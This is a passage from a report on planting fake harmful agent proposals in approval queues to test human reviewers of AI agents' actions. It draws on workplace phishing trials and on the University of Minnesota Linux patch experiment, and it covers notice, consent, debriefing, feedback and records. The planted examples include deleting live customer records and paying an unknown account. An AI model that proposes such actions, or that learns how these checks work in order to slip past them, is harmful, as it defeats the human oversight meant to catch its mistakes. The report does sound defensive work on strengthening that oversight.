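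The complaint about entrapment carries over in one respect. Murdoch and Sasse say that organisations blame users for failing an impossible task, and a reviewer's task can be impossible too, if the prompt and available tools don't let them discover the harm. Before using a planted proposal, the organiser should ask a colleague who knows the system to judge it with the same information and in the same amount of time. If that colleague can't tell that it is harmful, a miss would be evidence of a bad prompt, and counting it against the reviewer would be unfair.

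The table applies the five tests to three examples.

| | Delete customer records | Pay an unknown account | Change a named colleague's pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits a grievance | No | No | Very likely |
| Breaks a promise | No | No | Yes, if a fake rise reaches the colleague |
| Frightens people | No | No | Yes, if a fake cut reaches the colleague |
| Impersonates a colleague | No | Only if it names one as the requester | Not strictly, but it uses a real person's name |
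| Spreads | A little | Perhaps to the bank or the police | Very likely |
| Verdict | Acceptable | Acceptable with preparation | Unacceptable |

A good fake item is a request, apparently from an agent, to delete the records of customers whose accounts are still open. The reviewer's job is to stop such deletions, and nobody has a personal stake in the answer. A cautious reviewer may call whoever runs the database before deciding, so that person needs a quick way to check whether the request is a test. A reviewer who approves it may be briefly upset to learn that a real request would have destroyed live data, but the worry is about the work and ends when the organiser explains the test.

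The payment to an unknown account tests an equally important skill, and finance staff would expect a reviewer to catch it. But the alarm it causes could spread, as may have happened with the fake executive fraud at ETH Zurich's partner company. A reviewer who takes the request seriously might reasonably alert the bank, freeze a supplier's payments or call the police. The organiser should therefore tell the people who handle suspected fraud in advance, so that they can stop the alarm before it reaches anyone outside the company. The payee should be invented, and the account number should belong to nobody. The proposal also should not name a real employee as the requester, because the reviewer could suspect an innocent colleague of theft.

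The fake change to a colleague's pay is unacceptable even if the software blocks it and the organiser explains the test within seconds. The reviewer will have seen what looks like a colleague's salary and may still wonder whether the figure was real. The reviewer may resent a proposed rise, or feel obliged to warn the colleague about a proposed cut. The colleague, who never agreed to take part, could then hear a rumour about their pay that the company would find hard to disprove without publishing the real figure.

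An organisation may still need to know whether reviewers notice unauthorised changes to pay. In a large company, the organiser can use an invented employee in a department the reviewer does not know. In a small company, everybody would notice an invented employee, so the organiser could instead plant an unauthorised price change in an invented supplier's contract. In both cases, the reviewer has to check whether someone with the authority to make the change has approved it.

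## Advance notice, consent and debriefing

Even a planted proposal with unobjectionable content deceives the reviewer. An organisation can make the deception fairer by telling people beforehand that it runs tests, by getting their agreement, or by debriefing them, which means telling them afterwards that it was a test, why the organisation ran it and what it recorded. For most approval queues, it is probably best to have a standing announcement that tests happen, without dates, and to debrief reviewers after each one. In the best-known case of secretly testing reviewers, at the Linux project, the researchers did neither, and they later apologised and withdrew their paper.

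### Four levels of notice

If staff are not told that tests exist, the result reflects how they behave when they suspect nothing, which is usually what the organiser wants to know. But the organiser can only measure this once, because people talk after the first test. Giving no notice is also the hardest approach to defend to staff. *Phishing Campaigns and Their Pitfalls* (Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, 2020), a summary of the report by Volkamer, Sasse and Boehm, quotes Sasse's view that starting a campaign without informing staff is unfair and does nothing for trust in management.

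With general notice, staff know that tests take place but not when or in what form. The notice may make them a little more careful, but they can't limit that care to the days when they are tested. They can also ask questions or object before anyone has fooled them.

Some organisations might prefer to announce a specific test period, such as the second week of March. Volkamer expects some employees to click out of curiosity during such a week because they assume the email is fake and harmless, even though real phishing emails keep arriving. The Karlsruhe researchers also expect employees to question far more emails than usual, which slows their work. Nobody has measured either effect. Curiosity would raise the failure rate and extra suspicion would lower it, so the result of an announced week is hard to interpret. Reviewers of AI agents' actions have little reason to approve a harmful proposal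 out of curiosity, since they know it would count as a miss. They are more likely to reject everything doubtful until the week is over.

Reviewers who individually consent to a particular test on a particular day will look out for it. They could instead agree, when they take the job, to occasional tests over the next year, which would affect the results about as much as general notice does. Unlike notice, consent gives people a right to refuse, and if the least careful reviewers refuse, the team's measured catch rate will be too high. Employees may also agree only because they are afraid to say no to their employer.

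### Whether general notice changes behaviour

No published trial seems to compare staff who had general notice with staff who had none. In the large phishing studies, people with general notice still failed often. More than half of San Diego's staff clicked at least once, although they knew about the simulations. In the first ETH Zurich study, by Lain and colleagues, the company had told staff that it ran phishing exercises, yet 32% of participants clicked at least once and 25% took at least one dangerous action. The notice may have lowered these figures, but it still left plenty of failures to measure.

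A more pointed message does seem to change behaviour. In their later study, Lain and colleagues sent three fake emails to each of 4,554 people at a Swiss company with about 60,000 employees in 2021. In one group, anyone who entered login details got an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that a second failure would mean compulsory training. People in the control group were not told when they failed. Among people who failed at least once, 14.0% of the warned group fell for two emails, compared with 23.6% of the control group. For all three emails, the figures were 1.5% and 7.9%.

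The difference is unlikely to be chance, but its size is uncertain because only 136 people in the warned group and 127 in the control group had failed. The email also combined news of a failure with a threat and a manager's attention, so the effect of notice alone is unclear. Still, the result suggests that a recent, personal message makes people more careful for at least a few weeks. A line in a staff handbook that people read a year ago probably does much less. An organisation that wants comparable results from month to month should repeat its general notice on a fixed schedule, and not just before a round of tests.

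### What the phishing studies told their participants

In all three studies, the researchers relied on general notice and did not ask individuals for consent. The studies differed in what happened afterwards and in how the researchers handled ethics review.

| | San Diego | ETH Zurich, first study | ETH Zurich, later study |
|---|---|---|---|
| General notice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Individual consent | No | No | No, under a waiver from the ethics board |
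| Debriefing | None beyond the training page | None beyond the training page | An email to everyone, with 60 days to withdraw |
| Ethics review | Board ruled that it was not human-subjects research | Researchers did not apply | Board approved the study |

In the first two studies, nobody told people in the control groups that they had fallen for a fake email, because that would have reminded them about phishing and made the groups harder to compare. That reason no longer applies once the emails stop. In the later ETH study, nobody told the control group while the emails were going out either, but the company's security team explained the experiment to everyone afterwards.

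Only 14 of the 4,554 participants (0.3%) withdrew. That suggests few objected strongly, but it is weak evidence of approval, because some people surely never read the email and others may not have thought it worth replying just to remove their data from the study. The figure is more useful as an estimate of how much data an organiser loses by debriefing participants, which in this case was almost none.

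Ho and colleagues report that the San Diego medical centre assured employees that their performance on the tests would not affect their employment.

The researchers in the first ETH study did not apply for ethics approval because they received only anonymised data, which their university lets researchers analyse without approval. This reasoning is a little too convenient, because they did much more than analyse the data. They also helped design the experiment, and the company assigned employees to groups on their advice. At San Diego, the medical centre had designed the trial as part of its own effort to improve training, and the outside researchers asked their board for a ruling before they began work on the data.

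### When research ethics allows deception

The Belmont Report, a 1979 statement of principles that underlies US research rules, normally requires informed consent. It allows researchers to withhold information from participants only if doing so is truly necessary to the aims of the research, the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and there is an adequate plan to debrief participants where appropriate.

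Lain and colleagues defended their later study on similar grounds. They argued that no open study could have given equally realistic results, because people who know they are in a phishing study behave differently. They also argued that the study did participants no harm, partly because the employees already knew that their company might send them deceptive emails. They debriefed everyone and let them withdraw. The argument about harm depends on general notice, because without it the researchers could not have claimed that fake emails were a familiar part of working there.

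Review boards usually look closely at deception. Some low-risk research is exempt from full review, but HFC's *Exempt Categories* (2024), an American college's rules, withdraws the exemption if a study may deceive its subjects.

An employer's own tests usually fall outside these rules, which cover only research. US regulations define research as systematic investigation meant to produce general knowledge, and a company that tests its reviewers to improve its own queue does not meet that definition. Innovations for Poverty Action's *IRB Review Requirements* notes that a project outside the definition may need no ethics review. If the company plans to publish its results or share them with a university, it should ask a review board before the first test. Syracuse University's *HRPP Researcher FAQ* (2026) warns that only the board can decide whether a project counts as research on human subjects.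 Data protection law and the rights of staff representatives can apply whether or not the tests count as research.

The exemption has little to do with whether a test is fair, since publishing the result doesn't change the position of the reviewer who was deceived. An organisation can apply the three conditions itself, and the most demanding is that the deception be necessary. It needs deception only to find out whether reviewers look for harm during routine work, since it can use an open exercise to find out whether they can recognise a harmful script.

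### The Linux kernel case

The closest precedent for planted proposals comes from Linux, a widely used open-source operating system. People who want to change its core, called the kernel, submit a proposed code change, called a patch, which developers called maintainers accept or reject. Maintainers do roughly the same job as someone who reviews AI agents' proposed actions, except that the proposals come from people.

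In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested these maintainers without asking them. They wanted to show that someone could get harmful code into an open-source project by hiding it in patches that looked like improvements, which they called "hypocrite commits". According to an account quoted in Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*, they sent five patches from two accounts with false identities. One was an ordinary fix sent from the wrong account by mistake. Another was meant to contain a bug, but the researchers got the bug wrong and the patch was valid. The other three were flawed, and the maintainers rejected them all, though not always because of the flaw.

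Lu's web page stated that the university's ethics board had granted an exemption, that the experiment had introduced no bugs and that no user was affected. The board granted the exemption only after the patches went out. In late 2020, four researchers from outside the project complained to the conference to which Wu and Lu had submitted their paper. One of the four later argued in the comments on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) that an experiment on people can need their consent even if it does not injure them, because wasting their time is also a harm. The researcher added that in the rare cases where asking for consent would defeat an important purpose, an independent committee has to oversee the work, and researchers cannot approve their own.

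Another reader replied that a bad patch was trivial time-wasting, and that comparing it to medical experiments without consent made light of those experiments. The reader was right about the scale of the harm, but the maintainers had not agreed to give up that time. According to a comment on the same page, one reviewer had tried to mentor a false contributor, believing that person was a beginner.

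The public dispute came eight months after the test. On 6 April 2021, Aditya Pakki, from the same university, sent a patch that two developers questioned and one rejected. Edge (2021), in *Intentionally buggy commits for fame—and papers*, reports that Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, thought it was another round of the experiment. "Our community does not appreciate being experimented on," Kroah-Hartman wrote, and told other maintainers to reject anything from the university's addresses by default. Kroah-Hartman also prepared to remove 190 of the university's earlier patches and listed 68 more that needed checking by hand.

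Pakki had replied that the patches came from a new tool for finding bugs. Kroah-Hartman did not believe him, but this was apparently true. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) describes the April patches as poor work submitted in good faith. The ban therefore began when an experienced reviewer mistook an honest mistake for a test.

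The university suspended the research the day after Kroah-Hartman's complaint. Within days the researchers apologised for using the maintainers' effort without their knowledge or permission, and they withdrew the paper, as the Linux Foundation had asked. Sharma reports in *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'* that about seven dozen developers rechecked the university's past work and removed 37 patches. Three flawed patches, none of which got through, had led to all of this. The damage to trust was harder to repair. Guenter Roeck, another maintainer, told Lu that the affair had made him much less willing to accept small fixes from strangers.

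Michael Oakes, the university's interim research chief, partly attributed the ethics failure to a blurred line between studying people and studying computer networks (*Minnesota seeks rethink on computing ethics after Linux sting*, Times Higher Education, 2021). An organisation could make the same mistake with an approval queue if it treats planted proposals as a test of software.

The Linux kernel community has since written *Researcher Guidelines*, which allow anyone to study public code and messages but require explicit agreement and full disclosure for experiments on developers. The guidelines state that developers have consented to receive contributions made in good faith, but that sending deliberately flawed ones "is not consented to".

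None of this rules out planted proposals within a company. A reader pointed out on LWN that a workplace phishing test normally has a senior manager's approval, and that employees have accepted terms for using the employer's systems. The University of Minnesota had no such authority over the maintainers. The case applies much more directly when the reviewers work for somebody else, such as when a company's agent proposes changes to an open-source project or sends requests that a customer's staff approve. The company should not plant anything in those queues unless the people who run them have agreed and the reviewers have been notified.

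Kroah-Hartman's mistake could also happen inside a company. A reviewer who has discovered one secret test may take the next strange proposal for another. If the proposal is actually an agent's error, the reviewer may reject it without telling anyone that the agent is misbehaving.

### What to tell reviewers

The evidence supports giving general notice to everyone whose decisions the organisation tests, and debriefing them afterwards. Individual agreement is worth adding where practical. A team of ten can discuss the plan with the organiser before testing starts, and a new reviewer can agree to it on joining. Anyone who objects should be able to say so to someone other than their manager.

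Open-source researchers have tried a similar arrangement for larger groups. *Individual context-free online community health indicators* (2023) describes a study that began after the Linux affair and covered projects with up to 1,200 contributors, too many to ask individually. The researchers got consent from a leader of each project, posted a prominent notice and shared results only for whole projects. Some participants thought this was too cautious, which is understandable, because the study used data from projects that were already open and deceived nobody. *We do not appreciate being experimented on* (Feitelson, 2021) reports a survey of 224 developers and researchers after the Linux case. *Teaching Mining Software Repositories* (2025) summarises the finding as broad openness to research, provided it is transparent.

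A notice for the reviewers of an approval queue could read:

> From 1 March we will sometimes put fake harmful requests in your approval queue that look like ordinary requests from an agent. We want to know how often harmful requests get past our review, and what would help you catch them. The software will never carry out a fake request. As soon as you decide on one, a message will tell you it was a test. If you see no message, the request was real and your decision counts. Please treat every request as real, and ask colleagues about anything strange, as you normally would. We record your decision, your reason and the time you took. Only the two people named below see individual results, and nobody will use them in appraisals or discipline. We will send everyone a summary every three months. If you have concerns, please contact the staff representative named below.

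The organisation should make sure it can keep each of these promises before it sends the notice. The notice leaves out the dates, the number of tests and the kinds of harm, because reviewers could use these to decide when to pay attention. The summary can give the number of tests and the reasons for them once the quarter is over. If the organisation wants to use the results outside the company, it can follow the later ETH study and give reviewers 60 days to withdraw their data.

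Someone approving an agent's actions will ask whether a suspicious one is a test before deciding on it. *A Study of Different Awareness Campaigns in a Company* (2023) describes a phishing exercise in which nine employees asked the support team whether an email was really phishing. The team told them about the exercise and asked them not to tell their colleagues. The team answered honestly, but a habit of not warning colleagues would be harmful in a real attack.

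An organiser who varies the tests does not need employees to keep quiet about them. In both ETH studies, employees received the emails in random order and at random times, so a warning about one email would not have told a colleague what was coming next. Tóth and colleagues also designed their programme to limit the effect of such warnings, and never sent anyone the same email twice. Tests are easy to vary in an approval queue, because each reviewer can get different planted proposals on different days.

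### Whether notice spoils the test

Announcing a specific week for a test is likely to make people behave better than usual, so the organisation will overestimate its reviewers. This is much less of a concern with general notice, since so many staff at San Diego and in the first ETH study failed despite it. Most of the testers in Anthropic's coding study approved the dangerous command even though they knew they were being evaluated.

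The programme would not stay secret for long. The first reviewer to learn about a planted proposal would probably mention it to colleagues, and the whole team would then have notice from a colleague instead of the organiser. The organisation could delay this by never debriefing anyone, but reviewers who approved a planted deletion would then go on believing they had destroyed real data, or find out later that their employer had hidden the truth.

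General notice may still make reviewers more careful. If it does, the organisation gets better reviews just by sending an email, and the catch rate correctly describes how the team works under a permanent notice. The result would be misleading only if the organisation later stopped the tests and assumed that reviewers would stay as careful.

An organisation can use its own log to check whether the notice makes reviewers temporarily more careful, without deceiving anyone. It can compare how long reviewers spend on real proposals, and how many they reject, in the month before the notice and each of the three months after it. A brief rise that fades would suggest that the first month's catch rate overstates reviewers' usual performance, and the organiser should leave that month out of the results. Other things, such as the agents' tasks, may also change over those months, so a small difference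 is weak evidence that the notice had an effect.

Notice has another effect that is harder to remove, which is that a reviewer who spots a harmful proposal can reasonably guess that it is a test. If a reviewer gets ten planted proposals a month and one real proposal that is just as harmful, ten of every eleven harmful proposals are tests. The guess does no damage if the reviewer rejects the proposal anyway, but it may stop them from raising the alarm about the real one. The message after each test prevents this. Planting fewer proposals also helps, but it makes the measured catch rate less certain.

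An announced exercise can still be useful alongside the unannounced tests. If reviewers catch 90% of hidden harms when they know they are being tested, but 50% in ordinary work, they have the skill but lack the time or attention. If they catch 50% both times, more vigilance will not help much, and the organisation should improve what the prompt shows them.

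## Giving feedback after a test

Most phishing programmes immediately show a lesson to people who fail and send nothing to anyone else. A short message to everyone would probably do more good. Hearing about a failure seems to make people more careful for a few weeks, whatever lesson comes with it. The message works about as well if it arrives the next day, and people who passed can benefit from it too.

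### Telling the people who passed

At San Diego, nobody told staff who avoided a fake email that it had been fake. *Phishing feedback*, a trial with 10,844 employees of a health company in Florida, tested whether such people benefit from being told. Each employee got two fake emails, two weeks apart, and a random selection of employees got feedback in between. Of those selected, people who clicked on the first email were immediately shown a page that revealed the test and gave some tips. People who ignored it got a message from the security team a week later, which congratulated them on not falling for it and stressed the importance of reporting.

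Among people who had clicked on the first email, 40% of those given feedback fell for the next one, compared with 50% of those given none. Among people who had ignored the first email, the figures were 20% and 22%. Feedback also made these people more likely to report the next email (10%, compared with 7% without feedback).

The two-point reduction probably prevented more failures than the ten-point one, because far more people had ignored the first email than had clicked on it. If chance split both groups evenly between feedback and no feedback, feedback prevented about 50 failures among the roughly 480 people who received it after clicking, and about 90 among the roughly 4,300 who received it after ignoring the email. These numbers are rough because the percentages are rounded, but they suggest that an organisation that teaches only the people who fail could miss more than half of the benefit.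 Many of the people who ignored the email had probably never opened it, so the congratulations may have worked just by reminding them that phishing exists. The trial measured responses to only one later email, so it can't show how long the benefit lasted.

Dezhi Yin and three colleagues compared two ways of giving feedback in three experiments, published in *MIS Quarterly*. University of South Florida's *Falling for “fake” phishing* (2025) describes how they sent fake emails to thousands of people. Some got a lesson when they clicked, while others all got a message days later, even if they had passed. The message to everyone worked better, and people stayed alert for months afterwards.

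Yin describes the finding as one about employees, but the participants were students, who may have less experience of work email and less to lose from a mistake. Neither of the universities that publicised the work gives the size of the improvement, so it is hard to say how much an employer would gain. KnowBe4 helped to fund the research and donated software licences for more than 12,000 users, but this gives little reason to doubt the result, which does not favour the immediate lessons that the company sells.

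The message to everyone also arrived later than the immediate lesson, and either difference could explain why it worked better. Gert-Jan de Vreede, one of Yin's co-authors, thinks the delay helped. In Stevens Institute of Technology's *Casting a Wider Net to Detect Phishing Scams*, de Vreede argues that people who have just failed a test feel embarrassed and defensive, so they absorb less of the lesson.

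### Waiting until the next day

The later ETH Zurich study tested the delay separately. Lain and colleagues randomly assigned 4,554 participants to nine groups. After entering login details on a fake page, participants got the training page at once, an email the next morning linking to the same page, or no training. The researchers combined each option with a threat of compulsory training, a promised reward for reporting phishing, or neither.

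The table gives the results for four of the groups as numbers of people. It covers only those who failed at least one of the three tests, where failing means entering login details.

| What followed a failure | Failed at least once | Failed twice | Failed all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 127 | 30 | 10 |
| Training page at once | 151 | 32 | 1 |
| Training email the next day | 146 | 20 | 0 |
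| Warning email the next day, without training | 136 | 19 | 2 |

Of the 151 people who saw the training page immediately, only one (0.7%) failed all three tests. At the control group's rate of 7.9%, 12 would have. The difference is unlikely to be luck, but the benefit was limited to about 11 people, because the page hardly changed how many failed twice.

Such small counts can also vary by chance. Among people who got the next-day training email, four of the 103 who had been promised a reward failed all three tests, compared with none of the 146 who had not been promised one. The promise of a small gift is very unlikely to have made people more gullible, so the difference is probably due to chance.

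Lain and colleagues found no significant difference between immediate and next-day training. An organisation therefore doesn't seem to need to train people right after their mistake, as embedded training was designed to do. The result also doesn't support de Vreede's explanation, although one night may be too short for embarrassment to fade. It's more likely that the message sent to everyone in the student experiments worked better because it reached more people.

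The comparison wasn't quite fair, however, because supervisors had to make sure that people who got the next-day email went through the training within a week, whereas people who saw the page at once could close it. This supervision may have made the delayed version look better than it would on its own.

Lain and colleagues conclude that the training worked as a reminder, because a warning without a lesson worked just as well. They acknowledge that they never tested a reminder without either a lesson or a threat. Results from other trials are consistent with a reminder that wears off within weeks. The Florida trial tested people again after two weeks and found a clear benefit, while the Washington trial waited about 90 days and found none. Other differences between the trials might also explain these results, and the students who stayed alert for months are evidence against a reminder that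 fades so quickly.

### What people remember from the lesson

After the three tests, Lain and colleagues interviewed 25 participants, 20 of whom had failed at least two. Almost all of those 20 remembered the training page, but almost none had gone through it. Several blamed lack of time. One had closed it "as soon as I knew it was a phishing email test".

The few who did read the page felt they already knew what was on it. One listed its "golden rules" for recognising phishing, despite having fallen for all three emails. These people knew the signs of phishing but did not check for them. They described rushing through many messages, and one said that opening links was "just my way of working". More teaching is unlikely to help someone who works this way, though fewer emails might.

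Some people also misunderstood what had happened. One thought the training page was a feature the IT department had built to protect staff. Another was confident that they had never received a real phishing email at work, and knew that the company's tests had no serious consequences. The first ETH study suggested, but could not confirm, that training pages gave some people a false sense of security. These interviews confirm that this happens, but they can't show how often, because the 25 interviewees were volunteers from about 200 people the company had invited.

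If people stop reading once they know it was a test, the first sentence or two of the message should both reveal the test and explain what a real attack would have done. The wording should leave nobody thinking that a real attack was blocked. Tips can follow for anyone who wants them.

An example from the email itself may be more useful than general tips. *Roles of Feedback and Phishing Characteristics in Antiphishing Training Performance* reports four experiments with 652 people in which feedback based on examples taught people to tell phishing from legitimate emails better than abstract feedback did. The University of York's *Simulated phishing exercise* includes a copy of the fake email with the warning signs circled in red. But the evidence from real workplaces is less favourable, since Hydari and colleagues found slightly more repeat clicking after people were shown pages with notes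 on the email.

### Chocolate, points and threats

Before the tests, three of the nine groups in the later ETH study got an email promising "a small gift" (a box of chocolates) for reporting phishing. The offer made no significant difference to how many emails people reported or how many they fell for.

This is weak evidence about rewards in general, because the promise was vague and few interviewees remembered it. Some knew of the reward only because colleagues had posted their chocolates on social media. Still, almost all interviewees said a reward would not influence them, and one objected on principle: "I don't think you have to reward people for doing the right thing".

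Jensen, Wright and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Phishing Reporting Using Security Gamification*, had more success with public recognition. In their three experiments in a simulated workplace, publicly rewarding and punishing people gave the best balance between accurate and widespread reporting. They also warned that displaying the incentives publicly could lead to more false alarms. Participants didn't have to face the same colleagues the next week, so a real leaderboard could cause more resentment than theirs did. KnowBe4's *Phish Alert Button (PAB) Gamification Overview* describes a tool that companies can already buy, which responds to each report of a simulated phishing email with a new score, a reporting streak and a link to the full ranking.

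Burda, Allodi and colleagues, in *Phishing Reporting in Organizations*, interviewed 49 people at a European university who reported phishing without any such scheme, and found that they mainly wanted to protect the organisation and their colleagues. The university's IT team told people what it had found and done about their reports. Burda and colleagues cite earlier research in which such answers seemed to encourage people to keep reporting. A person who wants to protect colleagues probably cares more about hearing that a report stopped an attack than about chocolate.

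In the ETH study, the warning email reduced repeat failures, but the training email, which contained no threat, worked about as well. Click counts were also similar, with eight people clicking on all three emails after the training email and nine after the warning. The threat therefore had no visible extra effect, although supervisors put some pressure on people in both groups.

Lain and colleagues found no significant benefit from the compulsory training threatened in the email, but they could have missed a large one because so few people had to take it. Only about 20 people in the warned group failed a second time, which made the training compulsory, and some of them failed on the last test email, so there was no later test to show whether they had improved.

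Much harsher treatment can have a large effect, at least for a while. *Phishing feedback* describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues at a manufacturing company. Employees who failed a test were visited by the security team, lost access to the internal network for a time, had to explain themselves in writing and were told that their appraisal might suffer. They were 25 percentage points less likely to fail the next test than people who failed without punishment. That result doesn't show whether they would still admit to a real mistake, which fear of such treatment could discourage.

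### Announced drills

An organisation can also stop deceiving the people it tests. In Google's *On Fire Drills and Phishing Tests* (2024), Matt Linton argues for announced phishing drills by analogy with the history of fire safety. Some early evacuation tests surprised people as if the fire were real, and these tests were more likely to injure people than to improve survival. Survival rates began to rise only when buildings got wider doors, push bars and lighted exit signs. The surprise tests gradually became announced drills.

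Linton's sample email begins "Hello! I am a Phishing Email" and says it is only a drill. It describes what a real attacker might request, then asks the reader to report the message in the usual way. The security team records how many people complete the exercise, how soon the first report arrives, and how many reports have arrived after one, four, eight and 24 hours. These figures are meant to satisfy auditors, since Google has to run yearly phishing tests under rules such as FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services.

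No published trial appears to show that such drills work. Linton cites the first ETH study as evidence against phishing tests, but cites no trial of drills. Lain and colleagues suggest drills in their later paper, but they took the idea from Linton and did not test it.

Their results do give some indirect support. If phishing tests help mainly by reminding people of the threat, a drill could remind everyone at once without fooling anybody. It would also reveal practical problems, such as staff who don't know how to report an email.

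However, the analogy with fire breaks down at the most important point. In a fire, an alarm alerts people to the danger, and a drill lets them practise what to do next. With a phishing email, people have to notice the danger themselves. The people Lain and colleagues interviewed knew the warning signs but missed them in a busy inbox, and an email labelled as phishing gives no practice in noticing them. Google can more easily do without that practice because it uses login methods that phishing cannot defeat. Linton says that because of such defences, Google hasn't had to worry seriously about password phishing in nearly a decade.

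A company could find out fairly cheaply whether drills work. It would send an announced drill to a random half of its staff, then send everyone the same unannounced fake email a few weeks later and compare how often each half fell for it and how often each half reported it.

For reviewers of AI agents' actions, a drill is best suited to testing how they respond after a mistaken approval. The organiser could announce that an agent has just deleted an important folder in a copy of the system, then ask the reviewer to stop the agent, call the right person and get the data restored. The drill requires no deception, and it measures how much damage the team can still prevent after a mistake, which planted proposals cannot measure.

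### After a missed proposal

Phishing feedback can wait until the next morning, but a reviewer who approves a planted proposal needs a message at once. Otherwise the reviewer may start trying to undo a deletion that never happened. The message can be short, because the interviews suggest that few people would read a long one:

> This was a test, and nothing has been deleted. A real request like this would have destroyed the only backups of our customer records. The folder's full name was in the second line of the request. You can look at it again now or later. What would have made the problem easier to spot?

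The second sentence guards against a false sense of security. It has to be true, so an organisation with a later safeguard should describe that safeguard accurately. The third sentence points to the clue in this request instead of giving general advice about dangerous commands.

The question at the end may be the most useful part. A reviewer who answers that 60 requests were waiting didn't need a lesson, and the organisation should reduce the number of approvals or flag the risky ones. A reviewer who didn't know what the folder contained needed better information in the prompt. If several reviewers didn't understand the command, a training session makes sense, and it can be held the next day, when they have time.

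The message contains no threat, because the ETH results give little reason to think that one would help.

### After a caught proposal

When a reviewer rejects a planted proposal, the software should ask for the reason before it reveals the test. After learning that the proposal was harmful, a reviewer can easily claim to have noticed the harm, or honestly come to believe they did. If the reason shows that the reviewer saw the harm, a brief confirmation is enough. If the reviewer rejected the proposal for another reason, the software should also explain the harm.

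The phishing trials provide little evidence on whether praising people for catching a test improves their later performance. In the Florida trial, everyone who reported the first email got a congratulatory message, so there was no group of unpraised reporters to compare them with. Feedback did help people who ignored that email, but they are a poor match for a reviewer who has actively rejected a request.

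Praise could also do some harm. All planted proposals are harmful, so a reviewer who only gets feedback on tests will always hear that rejecting was right and approving was wrong. A leaderboard of catches would make this imbalance worse. The organisation should therefore also tell reviewers when they have rejected a harmless proposal, for example in a weekly list with the reason each one was safe.

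Catching a real harmful proposal deserves at least as much attention as catching a fake one. A reviewer who stops an agent from deleting live data should hear what would have been lost and what the organisation has done about the agent. If reviewers hear back only about the fakes, they may conclude that the organisation cares more about its tests than about its data.

### When to tell the whole team

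Sharing lessons with everyone is more useful when reviewers rarely fail. Reviewers who miss most planted proposals will nearly all get a lesson of their own soon. If they catch 90%, though, most will rarely get one, and a message to the whole team reaches many people who would otherwise learn nothing from the miss.

The organiser should wait to give feedback on a test proposal until every reviewer due to receive it has made a decision, because feedback makes the proposal useless as a test. A monthly message could then show one example, the clue that gave it away, how many reviewers caught it, and what the organisation has changed as a result, but it should leave out who missed it. In a small team, where people might guess the names, the organiser can combine several examples without saying how many reviewers caught each one. Every example also teaches reviewers what kind of harm to expect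 in tests, so the organiser has to keep inventing new kinds.

More frequent messages would probably add little. A reviewer who gets ten planted proposals a month already has a reminder every two working days, far more often than anyone in the phishing trials. But if a test uncovers a serious weakness, such as a type of script that almost nobody opens before approving it, the organiser should tell the whole team at once and end that test early, because a real agent could propose such a script the same afternoon.

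## Records on individuals and disciplinary use

Simulated phishing platforms usually keep each test result under the employee's name, although an organisation could delete it after giving feedback. Some employers use these results to discipline or dismiss people. Individual results can help an organisation find people who need support, but they are a poor basis for punishment. Punishment would be even harder to justify for reviewers of AI agents' actions, who could take more tests in a month than most email users take in a year.

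### What the records contain and who sees them

The San Diego medical centre recorded whether each employee had viewed each fake email, clicked on it and completed the training. According to Ho and colleagues, it also stored how many seconds people spent on the training page and which network they used. It later added whether they had logged in to their email during the test and how long ago they had taken the annual security course. The researchers saw random ID numbers instead of names, and the centre assured staff that their results would not affect their employment.

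Other employers show named results to managers. In Oregon's state government, employees can look up their own results, managers can look up their team members' results, and agency leaders get quarterly totals. Under Oregon EIS's *EIS Phishing Awareness Program* (2024), anyone who responds to four fake emails must take a refresher course. The software also notifies the manager, who should then talk to the employee about why it keeps happening.

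Purchase College in New York tells the supervisor each time an employee fails a simulated phishing test. Its *Policy and Procedure* (2023) also requires the employee to reset their password and complete more training within 21 days. A related organisation, the Research Foundation for SUNY, gives supervisors a fairer picture. Under its *CO Phishing Reward Escalation Procedure*, supervisors hear about an employee's second failure and also about eight good results in a row.

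The way a programme counts failures can give careful people a bad record. Oregon counts forwarding a fake email as a response, so an employee who forwards one to ask a colleague whether it is real could have a failure recorded. Oregon's programme document also sets no expiry date for failures. San Diego's staff failed about 13% of their tests. At that rate, an average employee tested monthly would reach four failures in under three years.

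Oregon may also let software choose the hardest email for each person, based on their past results. This could give employees good practice, but it makes comparisons between colleagues unfair, because people who do well get harder tests. The California Department of Technology's *Phishing Exercise Standard* (2020), revised in June 2025, has a similar problem, because it tells state bodies to turn on such features where they apply but also to retrain everyone who falls below a minimum standard.

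### From retraining to dismissal

Most organisations seem to respond to security mistakes with some kind of sanction. CREST surveyed security awareness professionals and found sanctions in over 90% of organisations. Blythe, Gray and Collins (2020), in *Human cyber risk management by awareness professionals*, presented research from the same project. The survey covered all kinds of security lapses, and it counted mild measures such as repeating an online course. CREST's *Phishing your staff* gives the breakdown:

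| Sanction | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| Informing the line manager | 63% |
| Repeating an online course | 51% |
| A meeting with a security specialist | 49% |
| Disciplinary measures | 42% |
| Reducing privileged access | 32% |
| Locking the computer until training is complete | 17% |
| Naming and shaming | 15% |

For phishing tests alone, training is probably the usual response to a failure. In the study by Schwab and colleagues, 179 of the British participants had experienced a simulation at work. Of these, 44% said that failing had consequences for the employee, and most of that 44% described training.

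Colorado College's *Cyber Security Training and Awareness Policy* (2024) sets escalating penalties for repeated failures. The first failure leads to extra training, and after the second the college tells the employee's supervisor. After the third, the employee and supervisor must both attend a session with the IT department, and the personnel department begins corrective action. The fourth leads to a meeting with the heads of both departments. From the fifth on, the college takes formal disciplinary action, which can end in suspension or dismissal.

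Employees can erase earlier failures by passing three evaluations in a row or by reporting a real or simulated phishing email, which makes the policy less harsh than this ladder suggests. It also gives someone who has failed a good reason to keep reporting. The college can also cancel a failure it recorded by mistake, but the policy contains no procedure for an employee to request this.

Some employers go much further. Joshua Crumbaugh, who runs a company that sells non-punitive phishing training, says in *How to address the repeat phishing simulation offender* (Monsanto, 2024) that several very large American companies dismiss anyone who fails three tests. Slashdot's *Phishing Tests, the Bane of Work Life, Are Getting Meaner* summarises a report that employees at Lehigh Valley Health Network lose access to external email if they fail a test and may lose their jobs after three failures.

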